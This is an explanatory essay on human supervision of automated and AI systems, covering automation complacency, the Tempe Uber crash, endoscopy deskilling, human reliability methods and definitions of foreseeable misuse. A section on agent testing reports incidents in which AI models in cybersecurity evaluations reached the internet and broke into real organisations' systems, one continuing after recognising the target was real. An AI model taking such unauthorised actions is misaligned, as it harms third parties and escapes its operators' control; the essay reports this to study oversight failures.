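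Merely expecting help may change how carefully people look. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments. In one, physicians found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. In the other, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when software was marking growths for them.

### Mode confusion and late takeover

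Many systems respond differently to the same action depending on their mode. Mode confusion begins when the mode changes and the operator doesn't notice, perhaps because the only sign is a small symbol on a crowded display. The operator then does something that would be right in the old mode.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket in June 1995 after a confusion of this kind. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose, and the receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, indicating the change with a few small letters. The autopilot followed this estimate, which didn't account for wind or current, and the officers checked the ship's progress against the same estimate. After more than a day, the ship was about 17 miles off course. Nobody on the bridge had made an unusual or reckless decision, but checking the position against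 an independent source would have exposed the error.

An operator who does notice a failure may still take over too late. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel and must act on very little information. The first correction may be too strong or too weak, and the operator must then work out whether the fault or the correction caused the odd response. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, so Bainbridge argued that the person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

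### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system, which was still in development, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator:

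| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Approaches at 45 mph (72 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, with the pedestrian in clear view ahead | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back its brakes for one second | Is looking down |
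| About 1 | Is still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Begins to steer |

The software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times. Each time, it treated her as a new object with no history, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The operator streamed a television show throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

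Complacency built up over months explains the operator's inattention better than Bainbridge's half-hour limit does. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and earlier on the night of the crash she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. The half-hour limit fits poorly because she had set the phone down at the start of the trip.

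The case is hard to classify. The operator was running the car for its purpose, on its test route, and did not intend or expect to hit anyone. But someone watching television at the wheel isn't trying to use the system properly, and Uber prohibited operators from using their phones. The NTSB described the viewing as both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. The decision to watch is best treated as misuse, and the failure to notice the pedestrian as its unintended result. An assessor who classifies the whole case as misuse may overlook how predictable it was that an operator with so little to do would get distracted.

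The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras that would have revealed the operator's phone use, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

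### Loss of skill

Bainbridge wrote that physical skills fade without use, particularly fine judgements of timing and force. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a decline in four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. After the introduction, the clinics used the software only on randomly scheduled days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three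 months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4%, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*, Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, calls the result the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

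The design can't establish that AI caused the fall. The days with AI were chosen at random, but every clinic got the software at about the same time and none served as a comparison. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 of the studied examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

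The results from days when doctors used AI raise a further doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI increased the detection rate by about eight percentage points. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined so much that the software could not make up for it, or perhaps something unrelated, such as the change in patients, lowered the rate on all days.

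Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues try to rule out other changes over time by arguing that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument also counts against a loss of skill from AI. They suggest that doctors who were used to the software became less motivated and less focused without it. If so, a reminder might help at once, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Okumura and colleagues have published a more reassuring observational study of endoscopists. A randomised trial that kept some doctors away from the software altogether could settle more than either study.

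### Errors in setting up and testing agents

Developers and testers can make a use error well before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models had to break into made-up computer systems to find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In six runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

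The people who set up these tests made a mistake in the technical sense, because they carried out their plan but the plan rested on a false belief. Each company could assume that the other had dealt with the connection. The earliest incident dates from April 2026, but neither company knew of the problem until late July, when a similar disclosure from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its records. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the runs as they happened or reading the records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

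Reading more records by hand would have been the weakest of these measures. Anthropic found the six runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A person who read 100 randomly chosen records a week would need four and a half years, on average, to find the first. Testing the connection once before the first run could have revealed the error in minutes.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though as the maker of the models it has an interest in that conclusion. Human error explains the open connection and much of what the models wrongly believed about their targets, but not everything they did. One model carried on after recognising that the system it had entered was real, while another stopped when it realised this.

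### Does a human supervisor make the system safe?

Companies often answer worries about an AI system by pointing to the person who supervises it. The reasoning depends on five premises:

1. The supervisor can see that the system is failing.
2. The supervisor understands the failure well enough to choose a response.
3. There is time to carry out the response.
4. The supervisor has the authority and the controls to do so.
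5. The supervisor will actually do it.

A supervisor prevents harm only when all five conditions hold in the same incident. If each condition holds in 90% of the incidents where the earlier ones hold, the supervisor prevents harm in about 59% of incidents (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She recommended designing systems to fail obviously and giving operators alarms for rare events. Alarms relieve people of watching for hours, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm itself is broken. Alarms also cover only what the system can detect. Uber's software did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, so an alarm that relied on it would have come too late to be much use.

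The second premise is weakest for the most capable systems. If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the supervisor can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge thought the supervisor could judge only whether the result looked acceptable. Her remedy was to have the computer use methods and a speed that a person can follow, even if that made it less efficient. This is practical for a software agent that can submit a plan and wait, but not for a car in traffic. Defenders of the premise can fairly reply that where stopping is safe, the supervisor only needs to know that something is wrong.

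Training helps least when operators have too little time to respond. Practice on a realistic simulator can make a response almost automatic, which saves a second or two, and Bainbridge recommended it for failures that develop at a moderate speed. For failures that take only a few seconds, she wanted the system itself to respond automatically and reliably. If engineers couldn't make it do so and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Uber's design did roughly the opposite by holding back the car's brakes for one of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash, partly to let the operator take control.

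The fourth premise held in Tempe, where the operator had a working brake pedal and full authority to use it, but that did not prevent the crash. The premise is more doubtful when several organisations share a system. Before the July review, Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection, but neither did. Anthropic's staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day they saw signs of a problem. Giving one named person the duty to check and the power to stop the work would be an easy way to strengthen this premise.

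Training alone is a weak way to ensure that the supervisor will act. Uber's operator had completed a three-week course and later refresher classes, and had received a performance award a few months before the crash. After the crash, Uber made changes that relied less on good intentions. It put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said that the second operator and the monitoring began to address the weaknesses in oversight, but gave no figures on how well they worked.

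Employers can also keep supervisors in practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This would help with both skill and attention, but would give up some of the benefit of automating. She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. A company that plants dangerous requests to test its staff should therefore tell them afterwards which ones it planted.

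Even with these limits, catching 59% of failures is better than catching none, provided the rest of the system stays the same. In Tempe it changed, because the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo had expected the two sets of radar to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own equipment active and an unresponsive driver. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course and also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

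After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's automatic braking on. A company that wants to rely on a supervisor instead of an automatic safeguard should first measure how often each would have prevented the harm.

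## Assessing what operators contribute

A company often has to decide how far to rely on an operator before anyone has used the system in practice. An assessor must then estimate the share of failures the operator will stop and weigh it against the harm the operator will add through use errors. Carmakers, chemical companies and nuclear plants have methods for this, most of them designed long before current AI systems.

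### Controllability in cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, to decide how rigorously they must develop a function. They rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3, where S3 includes fatal injuries), for exposure to the driving situation in which it would be dangerous (E0 to E4, where E4 is the most common), and for controllability, which is how likely the people involved are to avoid harm once the event has begun.

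| Class | Meaning | Drivers or others who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

The three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, from A, the least demanding, to D. When none of the ratings is zero, adding their class numbers reproduces the standard's table: 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Suppose a carmaker gives ratings of S3 and E4 to a fault that could turn the steering wheel at motorway speed. The function needs level D if drivers can seldom correct the steering (C3), but only level B if 99% of them can (C1). A more optimistic view of drivers therefore leads to less demanding engineering.

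The evidence that drivers can control a fault can be thin. If 20 test drivers face the fault and all of them keep control, the carmaker can be 95% confident that at least 86% of drivers would (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Under the standard's guidance, a test like this counts as support for C2, although 86% is below the 90% boundary. To show 99% with the same confidence, the carmaker would need 299 drivers in a row to succeed, which may not be feasible according to the guidance.

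Assessors using the standard also assume that the driver is fit to drive and takes due care. That assumption is reasonable when someone is steering the car, but doubtful when the car has partial driving automation, because the driver may have stopped watching. A carmaker could test for this by letting the feature work perfectly for an hour before introducing a fault. Drivers who know a fault is coming will tend to make it look more controllable than it is.

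ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but at the roadworks nothing in the car has broken. The software follows the old markings because it can't tell them from the new ones. Carmakers assess such limitations under a companion standard, ISO 21448, but they still have to ask whether the driver can avoid the barrier.

### Credit for operators in industrial plants

Engineers in many other industries use IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. It includes the risk graph, a branching diagram that leads to a required safety integrity level from 1 to 4. The engineer chooses each branch based on how bad the consequences would be, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could avoid the danger, and how often the unwanted event would happen without the protective system.

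The avoidance parameter has only two values, "possible under certain conditions" and "almost impossible". Choosing "possible" typically lowers the required level by one, which allows the protective system to fail ten times as often. This has about the same effect as assuming that people escape harm nine times out of ten. In the process industries, engineers are supposed to choose "possible" only if people will learn that the protection has failed, have an independent way to shut down or escape, and have enough time to use it. The driver at the roadworks doesn't meet the first condition, because nothing in the car alerts the driver to the steering mistake.

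Chemical companies also use layer of protection analysis, in which the assessor takes how often something goes wrong and multiplies it by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose an AI controller would overfill a tank once in ten years without safeguards. An operator is supposed to close a valve when a high-level alarm sounds, but fails to do so one time in ten. A separate automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The tank would overflow 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

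Assessors usually assume that operators will fail to respond correctly to at least one alarm in ten, however good the staff are, unless a more detailed analysis supports a lower figure. They can count on the response at all only if the alarm calls for a specific action that the operator has practised, someone is always there to hear it, and there is enough time to act. Companies often require at least ten minutes for a response from the control room, and longer if somebody has to walk to a valve. The company must also be able to audit the arrangement, and the response must be independent of whatever caused the problem. If an operator caused it by opening the wrong valve, for example, assessors cannot count the chance that the same operator will notice later.

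Safeguards can easily lose their independence when AI is involved. If the controller and the alarm use the same level sensor, a faulty sensor can cause the overfilling and silence the alarm. The assessor then can't credit the operator with protecting against that fault, and the estimated risk from it becomes ten times higher. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), by Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes several roles for AI among a plant's safety barriers. An AI application can be a barrier itself, for instance by shutting down equipment, or it can affect how well an operator performs, for instance by diagnosing the plant during a flood of alarms. If one application did both, a single fault could block the shutdown and mislead the operator, so an assessor shouldn't count the two safeguards as independent.

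### Estimating the chance of an error

Human reliability analysis replaces the flat one in ten with an estimate for a particular task. The field has many competing methods. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for Britain's workplace safety regulator, Bell and Holroyd (2009) found 72 candidate tools and acronyms and considered 17 of them potentially useful for major hazards.

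The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), developed for US nuclear plants, follows the steps that many of the methods share. The analyst breaks the task into small actions and looks up a nominal human error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for performance-shaping factors, such as stress, training and the layout of the controls, and for dependence between actions, and combines them in a tree of possible successes and failures. For example, an operator checking an alarm might have to read it, compare it with a separate gauge, choose a response and turn a valve. If each action fails 1% of the time and nothing later corrects an error, the whole task fails about 4% of the time.

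The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker because it can treat the task as a whole. The analyst assigns it to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error probability, and then selects from 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier M. The analyst judges what proportion A of that maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates:

error probability = nominal probability × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

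If the answer exceeds 1, the analyst uses 1.

Suppose an AI system in a chemical plant warns at 3 a.m. that a valve is in the wrong position. The operator has to check the warning against a gauge and, if the warning is correct, reset the valve by following a written procedure. This task fits HEART's type F, restoring or shifting a system by following procedures "with some checking", for which Bell and Holroyd give a nominal error probability of 0.003. The multipliers below come from *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016), and the proportions are invented for this example.

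| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion that applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 11 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Distraction | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Time of day | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The effects multiply to 18, which gives an error probability of 0.003 × 18 = 0.054, or about one mishandled alarm of this kind in 19. The company can use the same calculation to choose a remedy. Removing the time pressure would cut the probability to 0.018, and removing the distraction would cut it only to about 0.022.

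The proportions are the weak point. A second analyst who put time pressure at 0.5 and distraction at 0.8 would get 0.147, almost three times the first result, for the same operator on the same night. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors can reach very different results, and that some conditions may already be implicit in the task description.

Analysts can also count one cause twice. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to avoid this when using a simpler method that US nuclear regulators use. If a task takes longer because it is complex, the guidance says the analyst should decide whether complexity or lack of time is the main problem and penalise only that one, unless each is a problem in its own right. In the valve example, a burst of other alarms might both distract the operator and leave too little time. Penalising both effects would then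 overstate the risk.

The estimate also depends on the method. SPAR-H starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, and Whaley and colleagues say that nearly every event involves both. Before any adjustment, an analyst using SPAR-H would therefore give the operator an error probability of about 0.011, more than three times HEART's 0.003.

### What a second checker adds

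The plant could ask a second operator to check the first one's work. If their errors were independent, the probability that both fail would be 0.054 × 0.054, or about 0.003. But the second operator may look at the same screen, have the same training and assume that a respected colleague is right. If both read the same AI-written explanation of the alarm, it can mislead them both.

THERP has five levels of dependence for this. The analyst picks one based on how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. In the formulas below, k is the probability that the second operator would fail if the two were independent, here 0.054.

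| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has | In the example | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.054 | 1 in 343 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.101 | 1 in 183 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.189 | 1 in 98 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.527 | 1 in 35 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 19 |

With high dependence, the second operator catches just under half of the first one's errors, and an assessor who assumed independence would understate the risk almost tenfold. Training the second operator more would hardly help, because the formula's result never falls below 0.5, however small k becomes. The company would do better to make the two checks different, for instance by having the second operator read a separate gauge before hearing the first one's conclusion.

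An extra person can also make errors more likely. HEART includes unnecessary team members among its error-producing conditions, and Bell and Williams raised the multiplier from 1.03 to 1.2. The only new evidence they found was a study in which learner drivers failed their test 1.29 times as often with another candidate in the car. A study of driving tests is weak support for a multiplier that an assessor might apply to a control room.

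THERP's own numbers have a similar problem. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values behind its formulas never had a documented basis. The original handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park rewrite all five formulas as one:

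chance that the second action fails if the first has = [a + (100 − a) × k] / 100

Here a is the degree of dependence as a percentage. Setting it to 5 gives THERP's low dependence, about 14.3 gives moderate and 50 gives high. Researchers can then estimate a from the number of trials in which the first action failed (w) and in which both did (m):

a = 100 × (m − wk) / [w × (1 − k)]

They applied this to students starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they list, dependence ranged from 20% to 100%. Yang and Park conclude that a single discrete level can't represent such variety, but the data are too sparse to replace the old values. Each pair had 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. They also had to assume a value for k and used SPAR-H's 0.001, although the students failed some actions in a third of trials. For one pair, using that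 observed failure rate as k would reduce the estimated dependence from 53% to about 30%. Yang and Park reasonably reject the observed rates because earlier errors may already have raised them, but their result then depends on a value they didn't measure. Each student also performed both actions alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well one person checks another.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took another approach in a general method issued in 2021, which has analysts work out how the first failure changes the situation in which people perform later actions. For the valve, analysts would ask whether the first operator's mistake also hides the evidence that the second operator would need. This gives them a clearer reason for choosing a number, but they still need data to know whether the number is right.

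### When a better system causes more accidents

Assessors also make a mistake when they estimate the operator's performance once and keep using that figure as the system changes. If dangerous failures occur at rate f and the operator misses a share m of them, the accident rate is f × m.

Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and drivers miss 10% of these errors. The car then crashes once in 100,000 hours. An update reduces the errors to one in 30,000 hours, but drivers grow complacent and miss 50% of them. The car now crashes once in 60,000 hours, 67% more often than before. An assessor who still assumed that drivers miss 10% would have predicted one crash in 300,000 hours. These numbers are illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to any system with a supervisor.

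In general, an improvement backfires if the share of errors that people miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. In the example, the missed share grew fivefold, while the number of errors shrank threefold. The update would have reduced crashes if drivers had missed fewer than 30% of the remaining errors.

Drivers can't miss more than 100% of errors, which limits how badly an update can backfire. If they miss 10% before the update, any update that makes errors more than ten times rarer must reduce crashes, even if drivers stop watching altogether. If they already miss half, making errors more than twice as rare is enough. The danger is therefore greatest when supervisors have been doing well and the improvement is modest.

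Operators can also cause accidents by intervening when the system was right, for example by braking hard in front of a lorry. If they do this at a rate u, the total accident rate is f × m + u. Suppose drivers cause one crash in 200,000 hours this way. For each crash they caused, they prevented 18 before the update and a little over three after it. If the software improved to one error in 100,000 hours and drivers still missed half, they would cause as many crashes as they prevented. From then on, if its estimates were accurate, the company would do better to restrict how drivers can intervene than to urge them to intervene more.

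Multiplying f by m is correct only if m is the share of system failures that operators miss. Tests in average conditions can give a much lower share. Suppose that drivers miss 5% of errors in clear weather and 55% in fog, and that a tenth of their driving is in fog. If a test spreads its errors evenly over those hours, drivers miss 10%. But fog also confuses the car's cameras, so perhaps 80% of the real errors happen there. Drivers then miss 45% of the real errors, and software that errs once in 10,000 hours causes a crash about every 22,000 hours, rather than every 100,000 as the test would suggest.

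Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, calls AI a "dependent failure mode" and says the usual assumption of independence is inadequate for it. He doesn't show how to calculate the dependence. He suggests running a simpler, predictable safety system in parallel and switching to it when the risk rises. This could help with the fog, but only if the simpler system doesn't rely on the same cameras.

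### How far to trust the numbers

In the best-known test of these methods, a 1997 experiment described by Bell and Holroyd, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to estimate the error rates of 30 tasks without telling them the known rates. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method. With each method, the estimates correlated significantly with the true rates, and no method clearly outperformed the others. Kirwan and colleagues judged the accuracy reasonable but thought practitioners could apply all three methods more consistently.

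A correlation mainly supports using the methods to rank tasks. An analyst whose every estimate was ten times too low could still put the tasks in perfect order. That ranking would be good enough to decide which alarm to redesign first, but not to claim that a tank will overflow only once in 10,000 years.

Data on real errors are scarce even in the nuclear industry. In simulator examinations reviewed in a study for the NRC, nuclear operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. An analyst who divides those failures by type of task and working conditions has few left in each category. The researchers also made no claim about how operators would perform in a real accident. In other work for the NRC, researchers found that experts gave consistent estimates of error probabilities. But they had no actual error frequencies to check the estimates against, and experts with the same training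 can agree on wrong estimates.

To re-examine the published evidence for HEART, two of its defenders, Bell and Williams, assessed about 25,000 papers and found 180 that met their criteria, such as at least ten participants per condition and usable data on errors. They upheld 32 of HEART's 38 error-producing conditions, slightly revised the other six and added distraction and time of day. But they upheld a condition if there was new support for it or simply no new evidence against it, so 32 overstates how much they confirmed. Williams invented HEART, and his company co-funded the work. Bell and Williams are open about the gaps and say that the remaining questions concern how large each effect is, not whether it exists. But an assessor who has to put a number on a safeguard mainly needs to know how large the effect is.

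None of this directly tests the methods on people supervising AI. The earlier experiment with Claude Code, in which about 86% of paid testers allowed a clearly dangerous command, offers a rough check. An analyst might have classified reviewing the command as HEART's type F, a procedure with checking, and applied time pressure, distraction and time of day at full strength. The predicted error rate would have been 0.003 × 11 × 4 × 2.4, or about 32%. A defender of the method could fairly object that clicking through prompts doesn't fit type F, and that the analyst should have picked a less reliable type of task. But to pick the right type, the company would have had to know beforehand how its staff would treat the prompts, which is what it wanted to predict.

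Bye (2026), who studies nuclear control room safety at a Norwegian research institute, defends the use of existing methods in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. Bye argues that the person's role matters, not whether the software is AI. Most modern methods start from the person, so analysts can still use them. This argument is persuasive for the structure of an analysis. An operator who gets an alarm at 3 a.m. is tired and still has to notice it, diagnose the problem and act, whether the alarm came from an AI system or a simple threshold.

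It is less persuasive for the probabilities, because a fluent but false explanation may mislead an operator in ways that older alarms could not. Bye himself asks whether people will still be able to intervene after long periods of only monitoring, and whether there can be human oversight without human insight. He also notes that an AI system that is right 94% of the time falls far short of what nuclear process control requires, which he puts at around one failure in a million. An operator checking the system's outputs couldn't make up the difference. If the operator missed 5.4% of wrong outputs, the error probability from the valve example, a wrong output would get through in about one case in 300. To reach one in a million, the operator could miss only one wrong output in 60,000.

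Frequent changes to AI models also make operators harder to assess. Ringstad and colleagues observe that traditional software kept performing as it did when a company approved it, whereas some AI applications get better or worse as they learn. They want companies to repeat the approval throughout an application's life. The estimate for the operator should be repeated too, since the operator may need months to discover what a new model gets wrong.

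Ringstad and colleagues also criticise proposals for managing AI risk that treat people as the ultimate barrier and assume that oversight is feasible. A plant can check that assumption by mixing harmless false warnings in with the real ones. If the 5.4% estimate is right, operators should mishandle about three out of 60 false warnings. Ten errors would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low, and the plant would have to replace it with the measured rate. Three errors would be only weak evidence that the estimate is right, since a true error rate of 10% would also produce three or fewer about one time in seven. The plant should keep counting, and restart the count whenever it changes the model.

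## Use outside the intended purpose

The error rate for the valve alarm assumes that the operator uses the AI system for its intended purpose. It can't be used to predict what happens if the plant connects the system to a different kind of tank. A driver who switches on a motorway feature in a village is also using a system outside its intended purpose. Providers can't prepare for every such use, so laws and standards require them to prepare for the ones they should expect, but differ on which ones those are.

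### Predictable misuse

The usual definition comes from product safety. Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013) as a use that the supplier did not intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". It takes this wording from a 1999 guide by ISO and IEC. ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety, uses almost the same words. A typical case is a worker who reaches past a guard to free a jammed part because stopping the line would take ten minutes. KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, uses the term in its own *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* to mean the expected use of a machine, as opposed to the intended one.

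Machinery designers also have to consider reflexes and lapses of concentration, which are use errors rather than choices. The draft revision of ISO 12100 covers an operator's unintended behaviour and foreseeable misuse in the same clause. This makes sense for a designer because a guard has to stop an operator's hand whether the operator was careless or in a hurry.

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition is slightly circular because it uses "reasonably foreseeable" to define itself. The European Commission's *Recital 65* page, which explains the definition, uses the older phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" and adds that the provider should consider the characteristics and use of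 the particular system. The provider should also describe the resulting risks in the instructions for use, but does not have to offer extra training to deal with misuse.

The reference to other systems is new. A hospital's scheduling agent might, for example, start sending patients' messages to a symptom checker built for trained nurses, because the checker accepts text and returns an answer. The checker would then be operating outside its intended purpose, even though nobody at the hospital chose to misuse it.

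CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on AI risk management adds two notes to the Act's definition. One extends it to all types of relevant users, and the other covers both intentional and unintentional misuse. Under the draft, the provider therefore also has to plan for a driver misled by a brochure, whose mistake is a use error in the sense used so far. The provider has this duty regardless of what the driver knew.

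### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO 21448, the companion standard for cars whose software reaches its limits without breaking, divides misuse into direct and indirect (ISO, 2022). Direct misuse can help cause the car's hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway feature in a town, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse can't cause the hazardous behaviour, but it makes that behaviour harder to control, as when a driver falls asleep while a Level 2 feature is on, or makes the resulting accident worse, as when a passenger unbuckles a seat belt.

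The distinction is useful because direct misuse makes dangerous errors more frequent, while most indirect misuse makes drivers miss more of them. Suppose attentive drivers miss 10% of a feature's errors on motorways and crash once in 100,000 hours. If errors are five times as common on country roads, an attentive driver there crashes once in 20,000 hours. A driver who texts on the motorway and misses half the errors also crashes once in 20,000 hours. One who texts on a country road crashes once in 4,000 hours, 25 times as often as the attentive motorway driver. A carmaker could reduce the direct misuse by limiting where the feature works, but this would not stop drivers from texting.

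Under the standard, driving outside the conditions in the manual is misuse even if the car could have detected its location and blocked it. The term describes what the driver did, not whether the carmaker should have prevented it. In ISO's example of indirect misuse, harm requires an inattentive driver and two shortcomings of the car: a monitoring camera that fails to detect the inattention and software that steers the wrong way.

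ISO excludes deliberate alterations to the system, use with the intention to cause harm, and deliberate actions that "clearly violate" the intended use, which it calls feature abuse. The last exclusion is hard to apply. A driver who has read the manual and still switches on the feature in a town is deliberately violating the intended use, yet ISO gives that action as an example of direct misuse, which the standard covers.

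### Abnormal use

Medical device makers use two standards that divide the subject differently. ISO 14971, on risk management, uses the familiar definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, while IEC 62366-1, on usability, uses the term "abnormal use". IEC's *Medical devices* (2020) defines this as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and whose risk cannot reasonably be controlled any further through the user interface. Its examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. An action that the user intended but got wrong counts as use error unless it meets the definition of abnormal use.

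The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, gives the example of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms because they keep going off. It finds the condition about the maker's control puzzling, since what a user does and what a maker can prevent are different questions. But the condition is useful because it makes the classification depend on the device's design. If the maker could reasonably have built an alarm that staff can pause for two minutes but not switch off, the technician's action was not beyond further control, and the maker can't dismiss it as abnormal.

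IEC says that makers must still consider measures outside the user interface when a use is abnormal, such as a backup alarm at the nurses' station. US regulators use the term "abnormal use" in much the same way. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) lists violative use, reckless use and sabotage that interface design cannot reasonably control. The practical difference between the two definitions is probably small because both contain this limit on what interface design can control, although Medtec China, a trade publication, describes the international definition as much broader.

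### Whether malicious use counts

The definitions disagree most about people who mean harm:

| Text | Term | Knowingly breaking the rules | Intending harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and draft European standard | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Included if predictable | Not stated |
| ISO 12100 (machinery) | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Included if predictable | Not stated |
| ISO 14971 (medical risk) | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Included if predictable | Not stated |
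| ISO 21448 (cars) | Misuse | Included, except "feature abuse" | Excluded |
| IEC 62366-1 (medical usability) | Abnormal use | Included if beyond control through the interface | Included |

The AI Act's wording leaves open whether misuse includes malicious use. One reason to include it is that some malicious use is easy to predict. A provider of voice-cloning software, for example, can expect fraudsters to imitate people's relatives. Under the draft standard's note, misuse can also be intentional. But intentional misuse need not be malicious, since a driver can knowingly ignore a speed limit without wanting to hurt anyone. The Act also has separate cybersecurity requirements, which suggests that its drafters did not expect misuse to cover attackers.

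ISO's exclusion is clearer but may leave a gap. The car standard leaves attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities to a separate standard. Someone who uses a car's remote parking feature to push a person against a wall hasn't exploited a vulnerability or altered the car, so it isn't clear that either standard applies.

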